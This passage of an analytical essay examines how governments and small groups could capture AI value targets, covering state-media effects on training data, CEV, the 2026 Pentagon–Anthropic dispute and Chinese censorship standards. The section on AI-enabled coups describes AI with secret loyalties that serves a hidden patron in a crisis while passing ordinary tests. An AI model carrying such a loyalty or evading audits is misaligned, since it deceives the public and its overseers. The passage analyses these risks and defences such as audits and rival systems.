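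To test what such text does, Waight and colleagues continued training Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its original data. They used either scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web pages. All three made the model's answers to questions in Chinese more favourable to China's government, and scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers than the original almost 80 percent of the time. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it was a democracy.

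The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English and translated each pair of answers into one language. Nine assistants judged which answer was more favorable to the Chinese government, without knowing which prompt each answer came from. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance. When another language model was the judge, it picked the answer to the Chinese prompt more often for larger models than for smaller ones from the same company: 84.0 percent for GPT-4o against 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus against 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet. Questions from real users gave similar results.

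The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, answers in that language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference or the answers in the main language were slightly more critical. The companies have since retired most of these models, but Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for the newer GPT-5.5 across 38 countries.

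These percentages count how often one answer was more favourable, so a slight difference in tone counts as much as a flat denial. People who write in Chinese might also write more favourably about China without any pressure from the state. The Llama experiment is the best evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, because scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese text. But models are especially sensitive to the text they are trained on last, so 6,400 articles mixed into the original training data would probably have a much smaller effect.

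A developer who used such a model to predict citizens' values would rely on the same text, though none of the six studies asked a model what citizens value. The risk is probably greatest for small languages. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats its key phrases consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in the training data and mostly confined to one country.

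### Writing for the machines

The Chinese newspapers were presumably written for people, and their effect on models may be accidental. The researchers have no evidence that governments have tried to influence models, but they expect attempts. State media don't depend on subscribers, so they can leave their articles free to copy, while independent newspapers put theirs behind paywalls or sue AI companies for using them. Every such paywall or lawsuit raises the state's share of the text that remains available, even if the state publishes nothing new.

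*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model intended to represent languages more equally, reports that Russia spreads propaganda on the open web in dozens of languages. This does not show how the propaganda affects a model. A few thousand planted pages might have little effect among billions on a widely discussed subject, but much more on a subject that hardly anybody else has written about.

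The TildeOpen developers filtered their Russian data by topic as well as by source. They argue that on some topics the Russian web reflects a single state-approved view because of "legal suppression of the alternatives". A topic filter can catch copied propaganda on private sites, but it cannot supply the articles that Russians were afraid to write. It also gives the developers considerable power over which views go into the training data. They justify the filtering partly by citing European Union bans on Russian state outlets and decisions by Latvia's media regulator. A repressive government could describe its own filtering, including filtering that it requires by law, in much the same terms.

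### Guessing the values of people who can't speak

If people can't answer freely, a developer might infer their values from what a model has already learned. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) tests a method for this that starts with random answers to survey questions for a group, such as Nigerians. The method repeatedly changes the answers, looking for a set in which the model can easily predict each answer from the others. Someone who favours a larger welfare state, for example, probably also favours higher taxes. A chat model then uses the completed set as examples to predict the group's majority answer to new questions.

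On 180 questions from an international survey covering 13 countries, these predictions were right 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 71.2 percent when the examples contained the real survey answers. When the researchers scrambled the inferred answers so that just as many were correct but they no longer fitted together, accuracy fell by about eight percentage points, to roughly the chat model's level with no examples.

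The method did worst on Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. For each country, the researchers supplied four correct answers to the questions the model was least certain about, then ran it again. Accuracy for Nigeria reached 70 percent, compared with 42 percent when they supplied answers to randomly chosen questions. For Indonesia the figures were 61 and 54 percent, and for Britain 76 and 61. The answers described as human appear to have come from the survey's own majorities, so the test did not involve questioning people who might be afraid to answer honestly. Mahbub and colleagues attribute the benefit to these groups being scarce in the training data. That explanation makes sense for Nigeria but less for Britain, and three countries are too few to settle it.

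If the result holds up, it could help a group that a state has silenced. Suppose a government closes a minority's newspapers and the web contains almost nothing written by the minority's members. A model could identify a question on which its predictions of their views are uncertain, such as schooling in their own language. Honest answers to that question from a few exiles might then correct many of the model's other predictions about the group.

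But the government may have filled the gap with articles about how grateful the minority is for schools in the national language. The model would then be confident but wrong, so the developer would use the four questions elsewhere. Official doctrine is also much more consistent than a population's opinions, because officials write it to be consistent. A method that favors consistent answers could therefore favor the doctrine over the people's actual opinions. Asking some questions at random would help, as would asking about subjects on which the model's answers differ sharply between languages. Even then, predicting each country's majority answer would leave out a small minority.

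### Whether knowing more undoes indoctrination

An idealised target such as CEV is supposed to correct for some of the effects of fear and indoctrination. An AI that could read people's minds would know their views even if they were afraid to state them. Indoctrination is harder to correct for, because it changes the views themselves.

Suppose the party caused a famine, but Mira's school taught her that the party ended it and that loyalty to the party is the highest virtue. In CEV, the imagined Mira knows that the party caused the famine, but it is less clear what happens to her loyalty.

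One answer is that her loyalty would collapse, because it came from gratitude and she now has nothing to be grateful for. She would also learn why her school taught loyalty, and might abandon it, like Arbital's campaigner against green shoes. CEV would also have her grow up further with people from other countries, who could show her that decent lives are possible without the party. The party's censorship lends this answer some support, since the party would have less reason to hide the facts if it expected loyalty to survive them. But Kuran's theory suggests that the party may have another motive for censorship, which is to hide the size of the opposition from people who already dislike the party.

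The other answer is that Mira might lose the belief and keep the value. She may now care about loyalty for its own sake, as other people care about honesty. Learning that her school instilled the value wouldn't prove it wrong, since people are taught to value honesty too. If she wishes she were more loyal, the part of CEV that makes people more like who they wish they were would strengthen the value she was indoctrinated with. She would also judge any new argument by standards she learned at the same school, which may have treated doubt as a weakness.

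The optimistic answer seems right about hatreds and loyalties that depend on false stories, which may be a large share of them. The pessimistic answer is stronger for values that people have come to treasure for their own sake. An AI could extrapolate Mira's values from several different upbringings and treat her loyalty as unsettled if it appeared in only one. But many people's religion, or their attachment to a minority language, would fail that test too. If the designers exempted those and discounted only values that people learned under coercion, someone would have to decide which schools were coercive, and the party would probably name the religious ones.

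How an AI imagines a Mira who "knew more" also depends on its own information. If its information about the famine came mainly from state newspapers, it might give the imagined Mira a more detailed version of the official story. A superintelligence might recognize the bias in those sources, but a language model that repeats state phrases in her language would inform her poorly.

An elicited target has no such correction. When Mira says she values loyalty, that answer goes in unchanged. The organisers could give people accurate information before asking them, but the censor may forbid this, or the party may write the briefing. The advantage of elicitation is that the organisers can ask Mira again if the censorship ends and the target can still be changed, and she can then speak for herself. An idealised target could in principle help her sooner, but only by letting someone set aside what she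 says.

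## Capture through control of the developer and later changes

A ruling group can take over the organisation that builds the AI without interfering in how a fair target is defined. Suppose a laboratory counts all 100 citizens of the earlier example, predicts their wishes honestly and combines them fairly, and the result protects freedom of worship. Officials could still substitute a different target the night before installation, replace the engineers a year earlier, or change the system with an update once it is running.

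### A government at the laboratory door

Hibbard predicted something like this in his 2005 critique of CEV. He doubted that the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's small research group, could build true AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense or the Japanese government. If it did, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten the staff with prison if they continued or publicised their work. Officials might first invite staff who could get security clearances to cooperate.

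Hibbard cites the case of George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. Hibbard says the government reacted in exactly this way because the device threatened its ability to break foreign codes. But he adds that cryptographers have since published so much that the government has largely given up trying to suppress their work. The case therefore supports his claim that a government would intervene, but not that it would keep control for long. A seized superintelligence might be different, because it could help the government stop anyone else from building one.

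Hibbard also complained that CEV ignored politics. He read Yudkowsky as arguing that well-meaning and evil designers were equally likely to produce a dangerous AI, so there was no point in fighting over the design. Yet Hibbard thought a political campaign to stop other developers would probably fail, because voters would gain so much from more intelligent computers. This weakens his complaint, since a small group can hardly be blamed for avoiding a campaign it would probably lose. But the group could still have tried to influence who would control its own project.

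Yudkowsky did not start with politics because, he argued, the designer's intentions have no effect on the outcome until someone can reliably give an AI a goal. He compared arguing about the goal to planning the victory party before there is any prospect of a fight. He thought people enjoy such arguments because human minds evolved in tribes of about two hundred, where shouting about politics could achieve something. On one mailing list, he let people point out problems for free, but anyone who wanted to speculate about what CEV would decide had to donate $10 to the Singularity Institute for 48 hours of argument, or $1,000 for a permanent pass.

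He thought the choice of goal mattered too. In his view, a project has to succeed at every critical stage, and most successful revolutions fail at the last one, being nice. Hibbard's objection concerns that last stage. A laboratory becomes worth seizing once it can reliably give an AI a goal, so a group that solves the technical problem before turning to politics may have very little time left. Arbital partly acknowledges this. It expresses the hope that people will agree on CEV early and set up "commitment mechanisms" or checks and balances so that whoever later has the AI still carries out the agreement, but it doesn't describe any such mechanism.

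### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considered a check just before the AI began to act. The programmers would appoint a *Last Judge*, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or veto it. He wasn't sure that a finished theory of safe AI would require a judge, but he thought nobody should trust a procedure until they have seen it work better than they do themselves.

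Arbital uses the example of ancient Greeks building a superintelligence to explain why looking at a CEV system's result is both useful and dangerous. If the Greeks wrote in their own values, they would ask for glorious deaths in battle. Suppose they build a CEV system instead. If they refuse on principle to look at the result, an unnoticed error might turn their world into paperclips. If they do look, they can catch the error, but they may also be horrified to find a future without glorious deaths in battle and overrule it, which would impose their own values.

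A judge's horror is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. The abolitionists might be glad to see slavery gone, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. He thinks even the best future would have something in it that horrifies people today. A judge could easily recognise a world of paperclips as a mistake. It would be much harder to judge a world where the AI had let infants develop into something other than human adults, and the judge saw both weeping parents and wise philosophical justifications. Yudkowsky says if he wrote down ten such questions, he wouldn't get all ten right.

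Limiting the judge to one bit, accept or refuse, makes the temptation less dangerous, because a judge who could edit the outcome might gradually reshape it to suit personal wishes. Arbital adds that if the judge refuses, no other information should reach the programmers. Otherwise they might learn, for example, that the judge disliked the future of religion, then adjust the procedure and try again. Arbital suggests putting the volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the judge refuses. This would prevent the judge from revealing anything more and discourage frivolous refusals, but it might also lead a frightened judge to approve something terrible.

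A ruling group that appoints the judge can block any outcome it dislikes. In the country of 100 people, the party's judge would refuse a future with freedom of worship. Yudkowsky says that refusing before the final start leaves humanity no worse off, but the existing situation suits the party, which already governs, much better than the 60 citizens who would have gained their freedom. If the party kept the laboratory, it could also start again, as contributors with a veto could.

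Yudkowsky similarly forbids the programmers to adjust a running CEV system, because he thinks that would be taking over the world. They may still shut it down, vote as a team to do so, or leave that decision to a Last Judge. Eventually they must make a last decision to set the AI irrevocably in motion, after which they have no special role.

The rule is only a promise by the programmers, so it would not bind officials who seized the laboratory. It also doesn't fit today's commercial models, because companies keep retraining and replacing them, so someone always controls them.

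### Coups with fewer accomplices

The people most likely to misuse that control may already work in the company or the government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and they think a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

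*AI-enabled coups* mainly argues that AI could free rulers from their dependence on soldiers and civil servants, which now restrains even dictators. It identifies three things that would make a coup easier: AI workers loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and capabilities that only a few people can use.

An AI workforce that openly obeys only the president has no collective-value target to protect everyone else. A president who inherited systems with such a target would have to remove it first, and the people who maintained those systems might notice and object.

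A *secret loyalty* avoids that problem. The AI appears to serve the public but favours a hidden patron when the stakes are high. The developer can keep publishing a fair target, and ordinary tests may not detect the loyalty because the system follows that target almost all the time.

Exclusive access doesn't require any change to the public's AI. Officials could give citizens a model with a fair target and keep a much more capable one that follows officials' orders. Citizens could inspect their own model closely without learning anything about the officials' model.

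These arguments concern what more capable systems would make possible, and they don't establish that anyone has planted a secret loyalty. Plotters would also face the technical problem that Yudkowsky put first, though a failed attempt to make an advanced AI loyal might still be disastrous for everyone.

### The Defense Department and Claude

In 2026 the US government publicly pressured Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over what those models could be used for. The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, had used them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and wanted to be able to use them "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026)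 reported that the company imposed these limits through its contracts and through safeguards built into the models. The department wanted the limits removed, so its demand may have affected the models' behavior as well as the wording of a contract.

Both sides appealed to democracy. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, the company's chief executive accepts that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argues that in a few cases AI can undermine democratic values, and names mass domestic surveillance as one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later told Congress that the head of Anthropic shouldn't have sole decision-making power over what the department does, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

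Hegseth's argument has some force, because nobody elected Anthropic and a company that can refuse a government can do so for selfish reasons as well as good ones. But a limit of "any lawful purpose" has the same weakness as a target based on the law, since a ruling group may write the law. The department's position is therefore safest where courts and elections still work, but people there also have the least need for a company to refuse.

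Before the talks broke down, military officials threatened to use Cold War-era legislation to force Anthropic to comply, the German broadcaster DW reported. According to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on national security grounds. He added that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

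In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers and restored them after the government lifted the restriction on 30 June. Harris and Cho don't link this order to the dispute over military uses, but it showed that a government can make a model unavailable to everyone within days without changing its code.

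The department had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company brought two lawsuits. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a judge in California struck down the first designation in August as "unlawful retaliation". The judge also permanently blocked Hegseth's instruction to contractors. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

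Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the results differed. The appeals court didn't dispute that Anthropic had acted without bad motives, but held that the second law doesn't require bad motives. The department feared that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. It cited as evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority found the fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the second law required malice too.

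The majority also relied on Anthropic's power over the model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court still found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. A population that depends on a collective-value target has the same reason to worry about whoever trains and updates its AI, including a government that took over those jobs.

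Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The full court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The department can keep removing Anthropic's products from its systems unless a court intervenes.

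The dispute concerned two uses of a commercial product whose limits the company had set itself. It was not capture as defined here, because nobody was trying to change a target that represented the population. Contrary to Hibbard's prediction, the government did not take over the laboratory, but it had enough power over customers and exports to punish a developer severely without owning it.

Anthropic could afford to refuse because its defence contract was worth at most $200 million, while its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May. A developer that lived mainly on government contracts might have given way, perhaps without telling anyone. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials argue that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department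 dislikes could lead to a designation. The officials were supporting Anthropic's request for a rehearing, and they offer a prediction, not a count of companies that have dropped their safeguards. Still, a developer that watched the case would have learned that refusing can lead to a designation.

### Rules, audits and rival systems

Developers could make the target somewhat harder to capture by adding a rule that the AI must not help anyone, including the developer, seize power. Kazeev and Phan's fixed floor, for example, forbids an AI to help anyone gain arbitrary power. With such a rule in place, a company's head could not simply ask the AI to plan a coup. The plotters would first have to retrain it, which currently takes engineers and computing time and is likely to leave records. But the rule offers no protection after that retraining, so someone else must control who may retrain the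 system.

Publishing the target would also help, because outsiders could compare it with what the AI does. If the published target protects freedom of worship but the AI won't help a citizen set up a chapel, the citizen has evidence of a fault or a secret change. An AI that passes such tests may still have a secret loyalty, since it might act on that loyalty only in a crisis. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and enforce rules against misuse.

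Those audits would have to cover how the developer trained the model and whether the public uses the same version that the developer supplied for testing. Auditors would also have to repeat them after every update. Many safety tests measure dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, and a model could pass them all while following one person's wishes. If a government licenses the auditors, it can refuse a licence to anyone likely to report the government's interference.

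Competition could limit the damage from a single captured system. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. They also advise AI projects to share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders. If one provider's AI had a secret loyalty, the other providers' systems could keep essential services running and might help expose it.

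The dispute over Claude showed that competition can also weaken a developer's refusal. Axios reported that the Pentagon had announced an agreement with seven other AI companies for "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks. Having several suppliers kept the department from depending on one company's judgement, as Davidson and colleagues would want, but it also meant that one company's limits could do much less to prevent the uses it objected to. The suppliers were independent of one another, but the same government could put pressure on all of them. Rival systems protect people better when their developers answer to different authorities, provided that citizens can use systems other than the one their own government approves.

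Employees are another check. In February more than 100 Google workers asked the company's chief scientist for similar limits on military use of its Gemini models, according to Fortune. Their letter didn't stop the Pentagon from approving technology from Google and other companies for classified systems by May, but management had to deal with people who could resign or speak to reporters. A company that had replaced most of its engineers with AI would face fewer such objections. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to weaken resistance within governments and armies in the same way.

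### Who may change the target later

Even if a fair target is installed intact, someone will have to decide how easily people can change it. Yudkowsky noticed early on that an AI built to maximise a fixed goal won't let anyone change it, because a changed version would do worse by the current goal. He therefore looked for a goal that people could correct, and that would stay correctable as the AI rewrote itself. Arbital argues that even someone who wants to build in liberal democratic values would probably want to adjust their definition a little after more discussion, and might not want to be stuck with an improvised one a million years later.

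If well-meaning people can correct a target, a later ruling group can also rewrite it. If the designers make changes difficult to keep that group out, they preserve whatever the first authors chose, including their mistakes and any bias that a ruling group had already introduced. This dilemma applies to every collective-value target, however fair its other steps are.

Suppose nine independent guardians, such as courts and elected bodies, must vote on any change. If a change needs *m* votes to pass, any 10 − *m* guardians can block it.

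| Guardians who must agree to a change | Guardians who can block one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 |

A ruling group that comes to power after installation must win over five guardians to change the target under the first rule, and all nine under the last. But under the last rule, a group that wrote the target in its own favour can preserve it by controlling a single guardian. Each guardian added to the number needed for a change reduces the number needed to block it by one. A higher threshold therefore protects better against later groups but worse against the first authors, so the best choice depends on which is more likely to be the problem.

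The designers could require more guardians to agree to some actions than to others. Yudkowsky's distinction between steering and stopping suggests that three guardians might be enough to switch the AI off, while seven would have to agree to change its target. That would be sensible while the system is new and nobody relies on it. Once it ran hospitals and power stations, though, three guardians could demand almost anything by threatening to switch it off.

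The designers could also make it easier to add people to those whose values count than to remove them. Baum's example of women's suffrage suggests that a narrow electorate can correct itself by adding members, and a ruling group would find it harder to exclude its opponents. But if AI systems could gain standing, the ruling group could outnumber its opponents instead. It might train an AI system to share its views, make a million copies, and argue that fairness requires counting each copy.

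## How governments align AI with official ideology

*State-ideology alignment* means training or regulating AI so that its output conforms to a doctrine set by the state. A government can do this without capturing a collective-value target, by telling developers what their models may say and punishing those who disobey. Chinese officials have specified much of the process in writing, from a general duty to uphold official values to the number of test questions a developer should keep. Researchers have also measured how models from Chinese companies answer political questions.

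### The duty to uphold official values

China's main rules for chatbots and similar services, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August 2023. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text in English. Article 4 requires services to uphold the Core Socialist Values, twelve values promoted by the Communist Party that include democracy, freedom, equality, the rule of law and patriotism. It also bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The same article forbids discrimination, obscenity and violations of privacy, so it combines political rules with protections familiar in many other countries.

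An earlier version went further, stating in AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* that generated content itself "shall reflect the Socialist Core Values". Read literally, that would have covered even non-political content, such as a recipe. The final text applies the duty to the provision and use of the service, which leaves more room for non-political answers.

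The Measures cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to a university that trains an outspoken model without releasing it to the public, though other laws might. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Providers must explain their training data and labelling rules to inspectors who ask. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies block it.

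Suppose a user gets a registered chatbot to write a leaflet for a banned protest. Under Article 14, once the company discovers the leaflet, it must stop the model from producing such text, remove what it can, retrain the model and report the incident. The company does the censoring, and officials check that it has done so. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes this as an extension of the system China already used for social media, where platforms delete posts and the regulator can fine or close those that don't.

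The regulator reported that 238 services completed registration in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Officials ran an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025. According to the regulator's account, quoted by Pan and Xu, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

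A rule for every AI service offered to the public is much stronger than a condition that a government sets as a customer. When the US Defense Department demanded fewer limits on Claude, Anthropic could refuse and keep selling to others. A Chinese developer that refuses the content rules has no lawful way to offer the public a chatbot. The difference is smaller when the government is a very large customer, since a developer that sells one model to everybody may change it for everybody to keep the contract.

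### Turning doctrine into data and tests

"Uphold the Core Socialist Values" is too vague to train a model on, but a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, gives developers measurable requirements. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Its drafters include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and many of the companies that must meet it, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu. The prefix GB/T means that the standard is recommended, but regulators can use it when they register and test services.

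The standard lists 31 risks, eight of them under the heading of violating the Core Socialist Values. These eight include inciting subversion, harming the national image, encouraging separatism, promoting ethnic hatred and spreading pornography. Nothing on the list mentions content that attacks freedom, democracy or the rule of law, although these are among the twelve values. An essay in favour of jailing people without trial would seem to go against the rule of law, but it would be hard to place under any of the eight headings unless another law already banned it. So engineers receive these ideals mostly as a list of threats to the state or public order.

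Developers then apply the list at each stage of building a model. The standard's main text sets the 5 percent limit on data sources and the 90 percent pass rate for answers, while the other figures come from appendices included "for reference".

| Stage | What the developer checks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data sources | Share of a source's content that is "illegal and unhealthy" | At most 5% |
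| Filtering the data | Share of sampled items that pass | At least 96% when people check, 98% when software does |
| Keyword list | Size and upkeep | At least 10,000 terms, updated weekly |
| Testing answers | Share of answers free of all 31 risks | At least 90%, from a bank of at least 2,000 questions |
| Questions to refuse | Share the model refuses | At least 95%, from a bank of at least 500 |
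| Questions to answer | Share the model refuses | At most 5%, from a bank of at least 500 |

The limit on sources can remove much more than the offending text. Suppose a foreign newspaper's website has 100 articles, of which six would count as harming China's national image and the rest cover football, weather and cookery. Six percent is over the limit, so a developer is barred from collecting anything from the site. A state newspaper would easily stay under the limit. The standard also calls for developers to diversify their sources and combine foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, but it gives no proportion. These rules are likely to give training data a larger share of official text than the Chinese web already has.

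The 90 percent pass rate applies to the model's output before other software alters it, so a company can't rely on a filter that deletes bad answers. It has to train the model to give acceptable ones, and the standard suggests training on the test questions and then testing the model again. Officials therefore influence the model itself, and that influence remains if the company later releases it for anyone to download.

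The main text also requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. The bank of questions that a model should answer covers China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, with at least 20 questions on each. A model asked how China chooses its leaders risks failing one test if it refuses and another if it describes the process in an unflattering way. The safest answer for the developer is one that describes the official procedure and leaves out the criticism.

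A model that must discuss the political system without harming the nation's image will tend to give a partial account, even though no clause in the standard requires it to lie. Kazeev and Phan's distinction between laws that require silence and laws that require false statements misses this middle case.

On paper, a model could fail every question about subversion and still pass both tests. Suppose a developer's bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on subversion. A random draw of 1,000, the smallest sample for the test, would contain about 25 of them, and a model may fail 100 questions and still pass. In the test of refusals, a draw of 300 from a bank of 500 with 20 subversion questions would contain about 12 of them, and the model may wrongly answer 15. In practice, officials would probably catch such a model, because the regulator's audits concentrate on politically sensitive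 questions, according to a Carnegie Endowment report cited by Pan and Xu.

CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. A company that releases a new version every few weeks has little time for thousands of manual checks. But competition may not loosen the political requirements much, because a company can recover more easily from a month's delay in launching than from an order to shut down its service.

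The standard also provides for changes in doctrine. Developers should update their test questions at least monthly, and they must employ monitoring staff who follow national policy and adjust the system to match. They must also tell users that anyone who repeatedly enters illegal or unhealthy text may lose access. This warning gives curious users a reason to avoid politics, so a developer who later studied the conversations to learn what people care about would find less dissent than there is.

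All of this is called "safety". The Chinese word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. According to the translators' introduction to CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a draft of a companion standard, the term there includes both protection from physical harm and censorship of criticism of party rule. If a Chinese model scores 95 percent for safety, a reader can't tell from the score whether it is good at discouraging self-harm or at avoiding the subject of Tiananmen.

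### Companions with approved values

On 15 July 2026, further rules took effect in China for services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional contact, such as virtual friends and partners. The rules exclude customer service, work assistants, education and ordinary question-answering (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

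Most of the rules protect users from harm unrelated to ideology. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and must step in when someone seems likely to harm themselves. They also may not encourage emotional dependence or manipulate users into decisions against their own interests.

The political restrictions are stricter than in 2023. Besides the earlier bans, a companion may not promote illegal religious activity or "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of the past that challenge its own. The rules now also apply the Core Socialist Values to the training data as well as to the service. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that a draft also called for the data to "reflect excellent traditional Chinese culture", and asks how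 a company could turn that into a concrete procedure. The final text omits the phrase, but companies face a similar difficulty in deciding whether, for example, a collection of love stories conforms to socialist values.

A provider must assess its service and report to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that the provider has done this. For most violations that other laws don't punish, the maximum fine is 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), which is trivial for a large company. The stronger penalty is an order to stop the service.

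People may trust AI companions more than they trust a search engine. A lonely man who talks to one every evening might absorb the view of history it presents without ever asking a political question. The ban on manipulation would probably not help him, since it concerns unreasonable decisions that damage a user's own legal interests. In Article 6, the government also encourages providers to expand into cultural communication, child care and companionship for the elderly, according to a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026).

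### Refusals, omissions and false answers

A model can serve an official doctrine by refusing to discuss a subject, by leaving out awkward facts, or by asserting the official version. Users who get a refusal at least know to look elsewhere, while those who get a fluent but incomplete answer may never find out that anything is missing.

Pan and Xu looked for the first two and for false answers. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four from Chinese companies and five from American ones. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They asked each model every question 100 times in Chinese and 100 times in English, each time in a new conversation, except that they tested Baidu's Ernie Bot only in Chinese.

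| Model | Questions refused in Chinese |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% |
| Five American models (2023 and 2025) | 0 to 2.8% |

When the Chinese models answered, they generally wrote less than the American ones. They also gave more completely wrong answers, meaning ones that missed the key facts, though the gap was narrower. DeepSeek got about 22 percent completely wrong and BaiChuan and ChatGLM about 8 percent, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. BaiChuan's rate may be low partly because refusals don't count as wrong answers.

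The wrong answers took several forms. Asked about Wei Jingsheng, a democracy activist, one model replied that no official information in China identified him as one, and added that China is a country ruled by law. Asked about internet censorship, a model omitted the main fact, the Great Firewall that blocks foreign sites, and promoted the official view that the government manages the internet lawfully to create a clean space for the people. A third answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

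Pan and Xu treat such errors as signs of censorship. The reply about Wei fits that explanation well, but the one about Liu fits less well because it promotes no doctrine and would embarrass any official who read it. The model's training data may have contained almost nothing about Liu, because censors had removed the text long before, and the model may have made up the rest. Censorship would still have caused the error, but no engineer need have intended it.

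Chinese models might also refuse more often for reasons unrelated to the rules, such as weaker technology or different customers. To test this, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, which they chose by judgement and checked against a censored Chinese search engine. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. A model that was badly built or cautious on every topic would have refused them too, so politics must explain a good part of the difference.

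They also found that every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. They conclude that censored training text can't be the whole explanation. This argument is a little weaker than it seems, because models apply what they learn in one language to others, so asking in English doesn't remove the influence of Chinese text.

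Release dates also suggest that regulation led to the refusals. ChatGLM refused least often of the four Chinese models, and the version Pan and Xu tested came out before the Measures took effect. American models released before and after that date barely differed in how often they refused. But the Chinese comparison relies on one model from one company. Pan and Xu warn that their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals, and companies have since replaced all nine models.

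### Tests by a rival government

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has measured agreement with the party's claims more directly. It asked models about sensitive subjects and checked whether their answers repeated the party's talking points. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports results for a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The score is the share of talking points that each answer agrees with, averaged across answers. An answer that repeated one of four talking points would score 25 percent.

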